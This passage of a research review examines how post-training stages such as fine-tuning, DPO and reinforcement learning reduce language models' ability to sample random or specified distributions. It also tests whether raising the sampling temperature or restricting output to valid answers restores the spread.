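The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint of OLMo 2 from every stage of post-training. Jang and colleagues gave each checkpoint the same five requests.

| OLMo-2-7B checkpoint | Average TV | Change from previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | +0.031 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each account for a little over 40 percent of the total increase, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for about 15 percent. Noise could explain much of the RLVR increase. When Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second random seed, the average for Mistral's base model moved from 0.20 to 0.16, a larger change than the one from DPO to RLVR. But the four OLMo checkpoints came out in the same order in both runs, which makes a small real effect more likely.

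West and Potts also used games to compare the same three stages in the Tulu models built on Llama 3.1. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds against an opponent that could read the model's probabilities and always chose the move most likely to beat it, so a model that concentrates its probability loses. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the opponent searched one. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

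| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the loss of randomness in hide-and-seek, while DPO caused most of it in rock-paper-scissors. Reinforcement learning made little difference except in rock-paper-scissors at 8B. In West and Potts's single-number test, SFT alone also reduced randomness less than the later stages did. The agreement with OLMo 2 is encouraging, but it isn't fully independent evidence because the Allen Institute developed both recipes. The games also differ from a single request because the prompt includes the earlier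 rounds.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of a single stage. DPO always started from an SFT model, so its 0.090 is the effect of DPO on that particular model. DPO might have a larger or smaller effect on a base model, and testing this would require applying it directly to the base checkpoint. Each stage also uses its own training data, so a change after DPO could come from the method or from the preference pairs.

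### Adding the tuning update a little at a time

A sceptic could still blame the prompt. Jang and colleagues gave the base models three worked examples before each question, but gave the tuned models the question alone in a chat format. To remove this difference, they kept the base-style prompt for every model and changed only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a fraction α of the difference back to the base:

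θ(α) = θ_base + α (θ_tuned − θ_base)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the released tuned model. At α = 0.5 every parameter is halfway between the two, and at α = 1.25 the change from the base model is a quarter larger than in the released model. The modal probability in the table is the probability of the model's most likely answer, averaged over the five requests.

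| α | OLMo-2 base to SFT: TV | OLMo-2 base to SFT: modal probability | Qwen2.5 base to tuned: TV | Qwen2.5 base to tuned: modal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

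For Qwen2.5, the average TV rises by 0.261 between α = 0 and α = 1 with the prompt held fixed. When the tuned model uses its own chat format, the rise is 0.337, from 0.203 to 0.540. So roughly three quarters of the gap comes from the change in weights. The rest could come from the chat format, the missing examples or both. For OLMo-2 after SFT, nearly all of the gap remains under the fixed prompt (0.081 out of 0.085). These shares are approximate because the fixed-prompt results come from separate runs, which is also why Qwen2.5's base model scores 0.198 in the fixed-prompt run and 0.203 in the other.

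This is the best available answer to the argument that the comparison depends on the prompt, but it covers only one of the two possible formats. Jang and colleagues did not run the base models in the chat format, where the weights and the prompt might account for different shares of the effect.

The modal probabilities show that the two models went wrong in different ways, and that a rising TV doesn't always mean a distribution has become too narrow. If a model matched all five requests exactly, its average modal probability would be 0.46. Qwen2.5 starts above that and ends far above it, so it is over-concentrated. OLMo-2's base model is below 0.46, and its SFT version is at 0.477, which is close to correct on average, even though its TV is higher than the base model's. The SFT version must be too concentrated on some requests and too flat on others, or favour the wrong answers.

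Further training on non-instruction data does not seem to affect a model's random choices. It left Qwen2.5-Coder with an average TV of 0.168, against 0.203 for the base model, and that difference is no larger than those between the two seeds. This suggests that the harm depends on what the developer trains the model to do, and that a large change to the weights is not enough to cause it.

### The part played by the data

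Two other studies vary the training data more deliberately. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) first compared base and tuned versions of gemma-3-12b, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on seven datasets. Most of these record how a group of people answered a question, and one consists of random draws from an urn. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers to sum to 1, then measured their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the two distributions differ. The average was 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the tuned ones. This measure ignores the probability that models put on invalid answers, which was about half of the total for the base models.

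The tuned models diverged more in 20 of Sorensen and colleagues' 21 comparisons, although the paper says they did so on all tasks. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on the urn task, where tuning reduced divergence from 0.124 to 0.086. The same model is the exception in Jang and colleagues' experiment, where tuning brought it close to the requested 0.7 and 0.3. In both cases, Llama had the worst base model of the three families. Tuning may have helped it interpret the stated probabilities, and that gain could have outweighed any loss of spread.

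The researchers then introduced their own form of supervised fine-tuning, called spectrum tuning. Each training example describes a source and lists many answers drawn from it, such as one person's survey responses or numbers from a normal distribution. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. Because many different answers follow the same description, the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability to match them. On datasets held out from training, the average divergence was 0.069 after spectrum tuning, compared with 0.083 for the base models.

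In one variation, the researchers kept the method and the number of examples fixed and changed only the data. Training on about 3,900 examples of ordinary knowledge and capability tasks gave a divergence of 0.111. Training on the same number of examples from their own collection gave 0.086, close to the base models. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to harm the distribution much, but it does more harm when the examples come from tasks that typically have a single correct answer.

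In the second variation, they applied spectrum tuning to instruction-tuned models. The divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, as low as when they started from the base models. The test datasets were new to the models, so the models could not have memorised the right distributions. Either instruction tuning had left most of the relevant information in the weights, or the models could quickly relearn a general ability to match distributions. Both possibilities count against the strongest version of the view that post-training destroys this ability.

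In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied ordinary text instead of random choices. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, on 15 tasks such as summarising articles, solving maths problems and writing stories. They generated 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

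| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO | | | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines use the same sequence of methods but lose their diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since the fine-tuning examples for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. Its second round of fine-tuning restored some of the diversity that the first had removed, so fine-tuning can widen a distribution as well as narrow it.

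RL-Zero kept most of its diversity without any earlier fine-tuning, but this doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of narrowing. Some of the variety in its answers consists of mistakes. On a set of school maths problems, its versions got 49 to 61 percent right on a single attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think. Its training also rewarded things like correct maths and working code. When GX-Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the random choice itself, almost every run settled on one number. The effect of reinforcement learning on random choice may therefore depend on whether the training includes anything like a request for a random answer.

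These measurements of text diversity are only indirect evidence about how models pick random numbers. A model could write very similar summaries and still pick numbers evenly, or write varied summaries and favor a few numbers. The measurements do show that a method such as DPO has no fixed effect on diversity, so the OLMo-2 figures may not hold for models trained on another developer's data.

### Models that reason before they answer

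A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, which gives randomness another way in. If c stands for one possible chain, the probability of an answer y is

P(y) = Σ_c P(c) P(y | c)

The sum runs over all the chains of reasoning the model could write. Even if each chain leads to only one answer, the answers could be evenly distributed overall, as long as the model reaches each one equally often. The probabilities just before the final answer are therefore misleading, because the chain may already have determined the number. To measure the distribution, an experimenter has to count the answers across many replies or turn the reasoning off.

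Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked base and tuned models for a uniformly random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning turned off, and read the probabilities of the first token. The base version of OLMo3-7B was fairly even, with 4 as its most likely digit at 13.6 percent. The Think version gave 3 a probability of 69 percent and 7 a probability of 15 percent. The total variation distance from uniform rose from 0.11 in the base version to 0.65 in the Think version. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.12 to 0.77, and the tuned model put 97 percent of its probability on two digits. Ansari had found the same Qwen3-8B base model much less even, with a distance of 0.475, when asking for a number from 1 to 30 with a different prompt, so its evenness evidently depends a lot on the request.

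Gu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two of Google's Gemini models, and even with reasoning on, the digits from all four failed a chi-squared test for uniformity by an enormous margin. They ran Qwen3 at its recommended settings, a temperature of 0.6 with top-p and another filter on unlikely tokens, which probably made the counts more uneven than the model's own probabilities. Reasoning did seem to help a little, since Qwen3 became more biased without it and answered every request for a number from 1 to 100 with 42.

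Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent model, chose unevenly in a task about guarding servers. The prompt named four servers and told the model to inspect one, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. Over 1,024 calls, the model chose server C 70 percent of the time and server B 30 percent of the time, and almost never chose the other two. An attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the model chose uniformly.

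Reasoning may help so little because any randomness in the chain of thought also has to come from the model. Jang and colleagues told gpt-4o to draw a number u between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the request with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the correct rule is to return A whenever u is below 0.7. The model followed this rule in every reply, but its values of u ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. On the request for an even choice from 1 to 5, its answer matched u only 37.5 percent of the time. Across the five requests, the procedure lowered the average TV only from 0.52 to 0.48.

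When Gu and colleagues put a genuinely random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters converted it into digits that passed a test of uniformity. These models can therefore convert randomness they are given, but they don't generate a varied enough starting point on their own.

Results on other distributions are mixed but mostly similar. In *UnpredictaBench*, turning on reasoning for four models raised the share of problems they passed by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced many different numbers in its reasoning but kept giving the same final answer. With 20 samples per problem, its final answers passed 17 percent of the time, while numbers taken from its reasoning passed 47 percent.

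The clearest positive result comes from *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026), where the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1 Think model followed a normal distribution more closely when it reasoned at a temperature of 1. The model was part of a longer sampling procedure, so the result may not apply to a single request.

Karouzos and colleagues tried the opposite change, stopping Olmo 3 Think from reasoning before it answered. Its replies became less accurate on many tasks but hardly more varied, which suggests that the training, not the reasoning itself, had reduced their diversity.

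### Newer tuned models

Jang and colleagues also tested five models from later generations than gpt-4o or from other families. The table shows how each model answered 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, and its average TV on the five requests with stated probabilities.

| Model | Favourite, 1 to 100 | Share of replies | Different numbers returned | Average TV, five requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
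| gpt-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 | 0.52 |
| gpt-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 0.29 |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 0.47 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 53 | 89% | 4 | 0.47 |
| gemini-3-flash | 42 | 91% | 8 | 0.35 |
| deepseek-chat | 1 | 33% | 18 | 0.39 |

Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.5 gave the same number 200 times. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 was much closer to random but still fell short of a fair generator, which would return about 87 different numbers in 200 draws and rarely give any one number more than 4 percent of the time. Strong concentration is therefore common in newer models but not inevitable.

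A model can choose fairly evenly among the numbers from 1 to 100 and still do poorly on other distributions. On *UnpredictaBench*, which covers many more kinds of distribution, gpt-5.4 passed 15 percent of the problems and the older gpt-4o passed 24 percent. It is therefore too early to conclude that OpenAI has largely fixed the problem.

We also can't tell from these results what post-training did to the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the base versions of theirs, and Jang and colleagues did not test base versions of the other two. The flatter distribution of gpt-5.4 could come from gentler post-training, from training data that include requests for random numbers, or from a different base model. Among the matched pairs here, only West and Potts's Llama models are as large as 70 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues' pairs stop at 8 billion and Sorensen and colleagues'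 at 14 billion.

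## Whether a higher sampling temperature restores the spread

If post-training only widened the gaps between a model's logits, users could undo it by raising the temperature. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that some people suggested to Janus that the tuned model might simply be behaving as if its temperature were lower. The sharpening view also implies that a higher temperature would restore the spread. In practice, the gaps are often too large for the temperatures that companies allow, and a temperature high enough to narrow them sufficiently also makes thousands of irrelevant tokens likely.

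### How large a gap temperature can close

Temperature divides the gap between any two tokens by T, so if one answer leads another by g nats, the temperature that makes it exactly r times as likely is

T = g / ln r

Because T is positive, the gap can shrink towards zero but never change sign, so the most likely token at T = 1 is still the most likely at every other temperature.

Jang and colleagues consider a request for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A's log-probability should exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. If the gap is 14 nats instead, correcting it takes a temperature of 14/0.85, or about 17, but the OpenAI interface they used allows at most 2. At T = 2 the gap is still 7 nats, which makes A about 1,100 times as likely as B, so 200 calls would probably never return B.

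The table shows the measured gap between gpt-4o's two most likely answers for each of four requests, the temperature that would correct that gap, and the odds that would remain at T = 2.

| Requested probabilities | Measured gap (nats) | Requested gap (nats) | Temperature needed | Odds at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 14.75 | 0.85 | 17 | 1,600 to 1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.75 | 0.51 | 7 | 6.5 to 1 |
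| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 9.21 | 0 | No finite value | 100 to 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | Over 16 | 0.29 | At least 56 | Over 2,900 to 1 |

T = 2 would make a visible difference only for the three-way request, and even there the leading answer would be far too common. Correcting the top two answers may also leave the others wrong, because the same temperature applies to every answer. In the request split between 1 and 5, a temperature high enough to bring those two close together would also raise the probability of 2, 3 and 4, which are not allowed.

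A temperature that restores the spread for one prompt is also wrong for another. gpt-4o's gap between A and B was 6.50 nats without the sentence stating the probabilities and 14.75 with it. For the last request in the table, the gap went from 0 to more than 16. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, all 200 replies switched from A to B. The model seems to use the stated probabilities to identify the single best answer.

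With a gap of 14.75 nats, a user who tries every temperature from 0 to 2 will see the same answer almost every time, so the practical complaint in *Generative AI mode collapse* that temperature is useless is fair. The paper attributes this to flattened logits, which can't be right for these requests because flat logits would make the answers equally likely.

Temperature preserves the order of answers by probability when each answer is a single token, but it can change that order when a number takes several tokens. The software divides the logits by the temperature at each token, and Ansari points out that the result differs from applying the temperature once to the probability of the whole number.

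Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit, and the software allows only replies that form a number from 1 to 30. At an extremely high temperature, the nine possible first digits are equally likely. After a 7 the reply has to stop, so 7 has a probability of 1/9. After a 1 the reply can stop or continue with any of ten digits, so 17 has a probability of 1/9 × 1/11, or 1/99. Even if the model strongly preferred 17 at T = 1, it would now return 7 eleven times as often as 17. The total variation distance from a uniform distribution would be 0.51, and raising the temperature further would not reduce it.

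### Why very high temperatures produce nonsense

Even when each number is a single token, the permitted numbers are a tiny part of the vocabulary. A hypothetical tuned model might strongly favour one number between 1 and 30, much as the tuned gemma-3-4b favours 17. Suppose that, among the valid numbers, the favourite has a probability of 0.9996 and the other 29 share the rest equally, so each has a log-probability 11.2 nats lower than the favourite's. Suppose also that the vocabulary contains 100,000 other tokens, each 20 nats below the favourite. At T = 1, these other tokens have a combined probability of only 0.02 percent.

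| Temperature | Favourite's share of valid numbers | TV among valid numbers | Probability of a valid number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96% | 0.966 | 99.98% |
| 1.5 | 98.4% | 0.950 | 86% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.869 | 20% |
| 4 | 36% | 0.328 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 6.5% | 0.032 | 0.05% |

At T = 16 the valid numbers are nearly equally likely, but the model produces one only about once in 1,900 attempts. A temperature of 2 does not work either, because four in five replies are already invalid and the most common number still makes up 90 percent of the rest.

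A simple formula shows why the invalid tokens take over first. If M tokens are each d nats behind the favourite, their combined probability relative to the favourite is

M exp(−d/T)

The combined probability of M tokens, each d nats behind the favourite at temperature 1, equals the favourite's probability when T = d / ln M. For the 100,000 invalid tokens, this temperature is 20/11.5, or about 1.7. For the 29 other numbers, it is 11.2/3.4, or about 3.3. The invalid tokens would have to be more than 38 nats behind for the other numbers to catch up with the favourite first.

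The figure of 20 nats is invented, and in a real model some invalid tokens are more likely than others. Some, such as a polite opening word, might be almost as likely as the numbers, or even more likely. A real reply also has to stop after the number, and a high temperature makes that less certain.

Top-p sampling would help little in this example. At T = 2 the valid numbers have only 20 percent of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 would still keep more than 90,000 invalid tokens.

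### Trials at higher temperatures

In 2022, Janus tested text-davinci-002 at higher temperatures with a question that the model normally answered by saying there was no universal answer. At a temperature of 1.4, the replies hardly changed. At 1.9, they soon became nonsense, but they followed the same stock answer until the first nonsensical token. The imaginary model behaves in much the same way. Its most likely answer still dominates the sensible options, while nonsense becomes common.

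High temperature is more likely to spoil a long reply than a single number, because one nonsense token can disrupt everything after it. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being nonsense, a 100-token reply has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, while a one-token number has only a 1 percent chance of being nonsense. Janus's trial therefore shows the problem clearly, but random numbers would be affected to the same degree only at a higher temperature.

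Janus also noticed that the most likely alternatives to the favoured words were usually still reasonable, even though their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero, which suggests that tuning had not thoroughly mixed good continuations with bad ones. Janus considered removing or weakening the extremely likely tokens and rescaling the rest, but rejected this as a general solution. Some tokens in ordinary text should be almost certain, such as the second half of a word, and identifying them would require understanding the text. That objection is weaker for a one-token random number, because no permitted number should be almost certain when the prompt requests a uniform choice.

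West and Potts tested whether the Llama base model was better at generating random numbers only because its distribution had more entropy. They sampled the 8B models at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. For each tuned version, they chose the lowest temperature at which the entropy of its next-token distribution was at least as high as the base model's.

Every tuned version was still further from uniform than the base model, although in many cases its entropy was now much higher. West and Potts infer that the higher temperature moved probability to invalid answers instead of evening out the numbers. They do not give the share of invalid replies at each temperature, but the explanation is plausible, because entropy over the whole vocabulary does not reliably show how evenly a model spreads probability over the permitted numbers. In the imaginary model at T = 2, the favourite number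 still makes up 90 percent of the valid answers, even though the entropy of the next token is 9.9 nats, almost three times the 3.4 nats of a perfectly even choice from 1 to 30.

The experiment is good evidence that raising entropy is not enough to match the base model, but weaker evidence that no temperature would work. The researchers used the lowest temperature that matched the base model's entropy, and a higher one might have spread the valid numbers more evenly while producing more invalid replies.

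Jang and colleagues also varied gpt-4o's sampler settings, but on survey questions instead of random numbers. The model answered 13 opinion questions in the role of 100 different people, and they compared the pooled answers with those of real respondents. The average total variation distance (TV) between the two fell from 0.490 at T = 0.7 to 0.479 at 1.0, 0.471 at 1.3 and 0.463 at 1.5. Changing top-p made no consistent difference.

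The fall of 0.016 between T = 1.0 and T = 1.5 is small, and some of it may be noise, since the same default setting gave 0.479 in the temperature test and 0.489 in the top-p test. A survey is also a poor substitute for a random choice, because a particular person may have a firm opinion and ought to give the same answer each time. Still, the test shows that a moderate increase in temperature may change very little. The researchers also asked each of 20 other questions 50 times. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased the average entropy of the answers by only 0.069 nats, from 0.145, while the maximum for a five-option question is 1.609.

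### Exact calculations for 29 sampler settings

Ansari tested temperature more systematically, combining seven values from 0.1 to 2.0 with four rules for discarding tokens. Ansari also tested greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Only one of the seven temperatures, 2.0, is above 1.

At T = 2.0, the paper reports how closely the two computers agreed but not how far the models were from uniform. The median TV between the computers was 0.014, and the most likely number was the same on both in 96.1 percent of 560 comparisons. At T = 0.1, the most likely number matched 93.2 percent of the time. The median TV was zero, but a tenth of the comparisons differed by more than about 0.16, compared with 0.026 at T = 2.0. Dividing the logits by 0.1 makes every gap between them ten times as large, including gaps caused by rounding, so when two numbers are almost tied, the most likely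 number can differ between the computers.

In one of Ansari's results, temperature substantially affected a tuned model. Without prefill, Qwen3-0.6B's most likely number had 0.579 of the valid probability at T = 0.7 and 0.358 at T = 1.0. The probability of a valid answer rose from 0.150 to 0.211. Opening words such as "Sure" were more likely than the numbers, and the higher temperature narrowed that gap. Raising the temperature can increase the share of valid answers when they start out less likely than the alternatives, although it reduces their share when they start out more likely.

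This also means that a tuned model's distribution is not literally the same at every temperature. How much it changes depends on the gaps between its logits, which are modest in some tuned models.

Discarding unlikely tokens had little effect in most of Ansari's calculations. At T = 1, a top-p of 0.95 added a median of 0.035 to the TV from uniform, and at most 0.082. Tuning changed the TV by at least 0.115 in each of the 15 pairs, so ordinary truncation cannot explain the gap between base and tuned models. A small effect from truncation is expected, because a top-p of 0.95 discards at most 5 percent of the probability at each token.

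Truncation can matter more when valid answers have a low total probability. For Qwen3-0.6B at T = 0.7, bare numbers had only 15 percent of the probability, so discarding less than 5 percent of the total could remove almost a third of the numbers' share. The effect differed between two computers, evidently because tiny rounding differences changed which numbers were kept. On one, truncation raised the favourite's share from 0.579 to 0.799 and left only 5 of the 30 numbers. On the other, it raised the share from 0.581 to 0.683 and left 11.

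### Lowering the base model's temperature

For gemma-3-4b, tuning apparently isn't equivalent to lowering the temperature. The tuned model almost always answers 17, but the base model gives 5 a higher probability than 17, and lowering its temperature would widen that gap. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds of 5 over 17 would rise from about 2 to 1 to roughly 800 to 1, and at 0 the base model would always answer 5.

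A higher temperature could bring the tuned model's distribution close to uniform, but it could not recover the base model's distribution. The tuned model's most likely answer is 17, and it would remain so at any temperature. The most likely of 30 valid answers must have a probability of at least 1/30, or 0.033, but the base model gave 17 a probability of only 0.031.

Both calculations apply the temperature to each number as a whole, not to its separate tokens. If a tokeniser splits 17 into two digits, a real sampler at a low temperature would choose the most likely first digit. That might be 1 or 2, because so many numbers in the range start with them, and the sampler would then never produce 5. The calculations are still a fair test of whether tuning sharpened the base model's preferences among numbers. In 12 of Ansari's 15 pairs the favourite number changed, so no change of temperature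 applied this way can turn one distribution into the other.

A higher temperature might work better for the three pairs in which the base and tuned models have the same favourite number. Researchers could use Ansari's published distributions to find the temperature that brings each tuned model closest to its base model, then measure the remaining TV. If it were near zero, tuning would have acted like a change of temperature in that pair. If it were large, tuning would also have rearranged the probabilities of the other numbers.

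*Mysteries of mode collapse* makes a related claim about ordinary text, that the favoured tokens stood out more sharply than they would in the base model at a low temperature. Janus based this on examples, so Ansari's exact figures are better evidence, although they cover only numbers.

### Restricting the choice to valid answers

Someone who runs an open model can prevent invalid replies by setting the probability of every token outside the permitted set to zero and rescaling the rest. Ansari recommends sampling this way. The restriction would stop Qwen3-0.6B from opening with "Sure" and make very high temperatures usable. With it, the imaginary model at T = 16 gives a valid number every time, and its distribution has a TV of only 0.032 from uniform.

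However, restricting sampling to valid answers does not by itself make their distribution more even. Ansari's TV figures already describe the distribution among valid answers, so they show what restriction alone would achieve. For gemma-3-4b with prefill, the valid mass was 1.000 to three decimal places and the TV was 0.966, so restriction would remove almost nothing and the model would still answer 17 nearly every time.

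When sampling is restricted to valid answers and each answer is a single token, a high enough temperature makes any model's distribution almost uniform. At that temperature, the model's preferences no longer matter, and an ordinary random number generator would give the same result with less computation. For numbers with several tokens, the software also has to apply the temperature to whole answers instead of to each token separately.

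Uneven probabilities are harder to produce by changing the temperature. If gpt-4o could choose only between A and B, a temperature of about 17 would give the requested 0.7 and 0.3, but someone would have to calculate that temperature from the target and the measured gap. Anyone who already knows the target could sample from it directly. If a model ranks two answers in the wrong order, no temperature will correct the order.

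Raising the temperature is most useful when the gaps are small and invalid tokens are much less likely than valid ones. SmolLM2-1.7B is probably the best candidate among Ansari's pairs. Tuning raised its TV from 0.145 to 0.260 and its entropy shortfall (how far its entropy is below the maximum) from 0.059 to 0.208 nats. Near a uniform distribution, multiplying every gap by the same factor multiplies the TV by about that factor and the shortfall by about its square. Both changes suggest a factor between 1.8 and 1.9. Sampling the tuned model at a temperature just below 2 might therefore make it about as even as its base model, as long as the software excludes invalid tokens. This is a rough estimate of overall evenness, and individual numbers might not return to their old probabilities.

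For a closed model, Ansari suggests drawing the number with an external generator and passing it to the model. Jang and colleagues instead had gpt-4o write out the probability of each answer and used a separate program to do the sampling. Across their five requests, the average TV was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when the model chose the answers itself. The prompts already stated or implied the probabilities, so the model mainly had to repeat them, which makes the improvement less impressive. The result still shows that the model understood the requests it failed to carry out when choosing the answers itself.

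### Services that still accept a temperature setting

Several companies have removed the temperature setting from at least some of their recent models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a temperature, according to a reply from Cursor in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on the code editor's support forum. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, ignores these settings if a user supplies them.

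OpenAI's rules on changing the temperature vary by model. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the model supports only the default temperature of 1. A user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that gpt-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning level is "none". These are users' reports, and the rules may have changed for later models.

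An example in Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* sets a temperature for gemini-3.5-flash, but Google has deprecated the setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it has no effect on them.

A service that ignores the temperature setting is worse for researchers than one that rejects it. A researcher could request temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, receive replies all sampled at the same temperature, and wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the model. Researchers can check for this by running the same settings on a prompt with many plausible continuations, where a real change in temperature should be easy to see. Open models avoid the problem because whoever runs them can set the temperature and inspect the probabilities before sampling.
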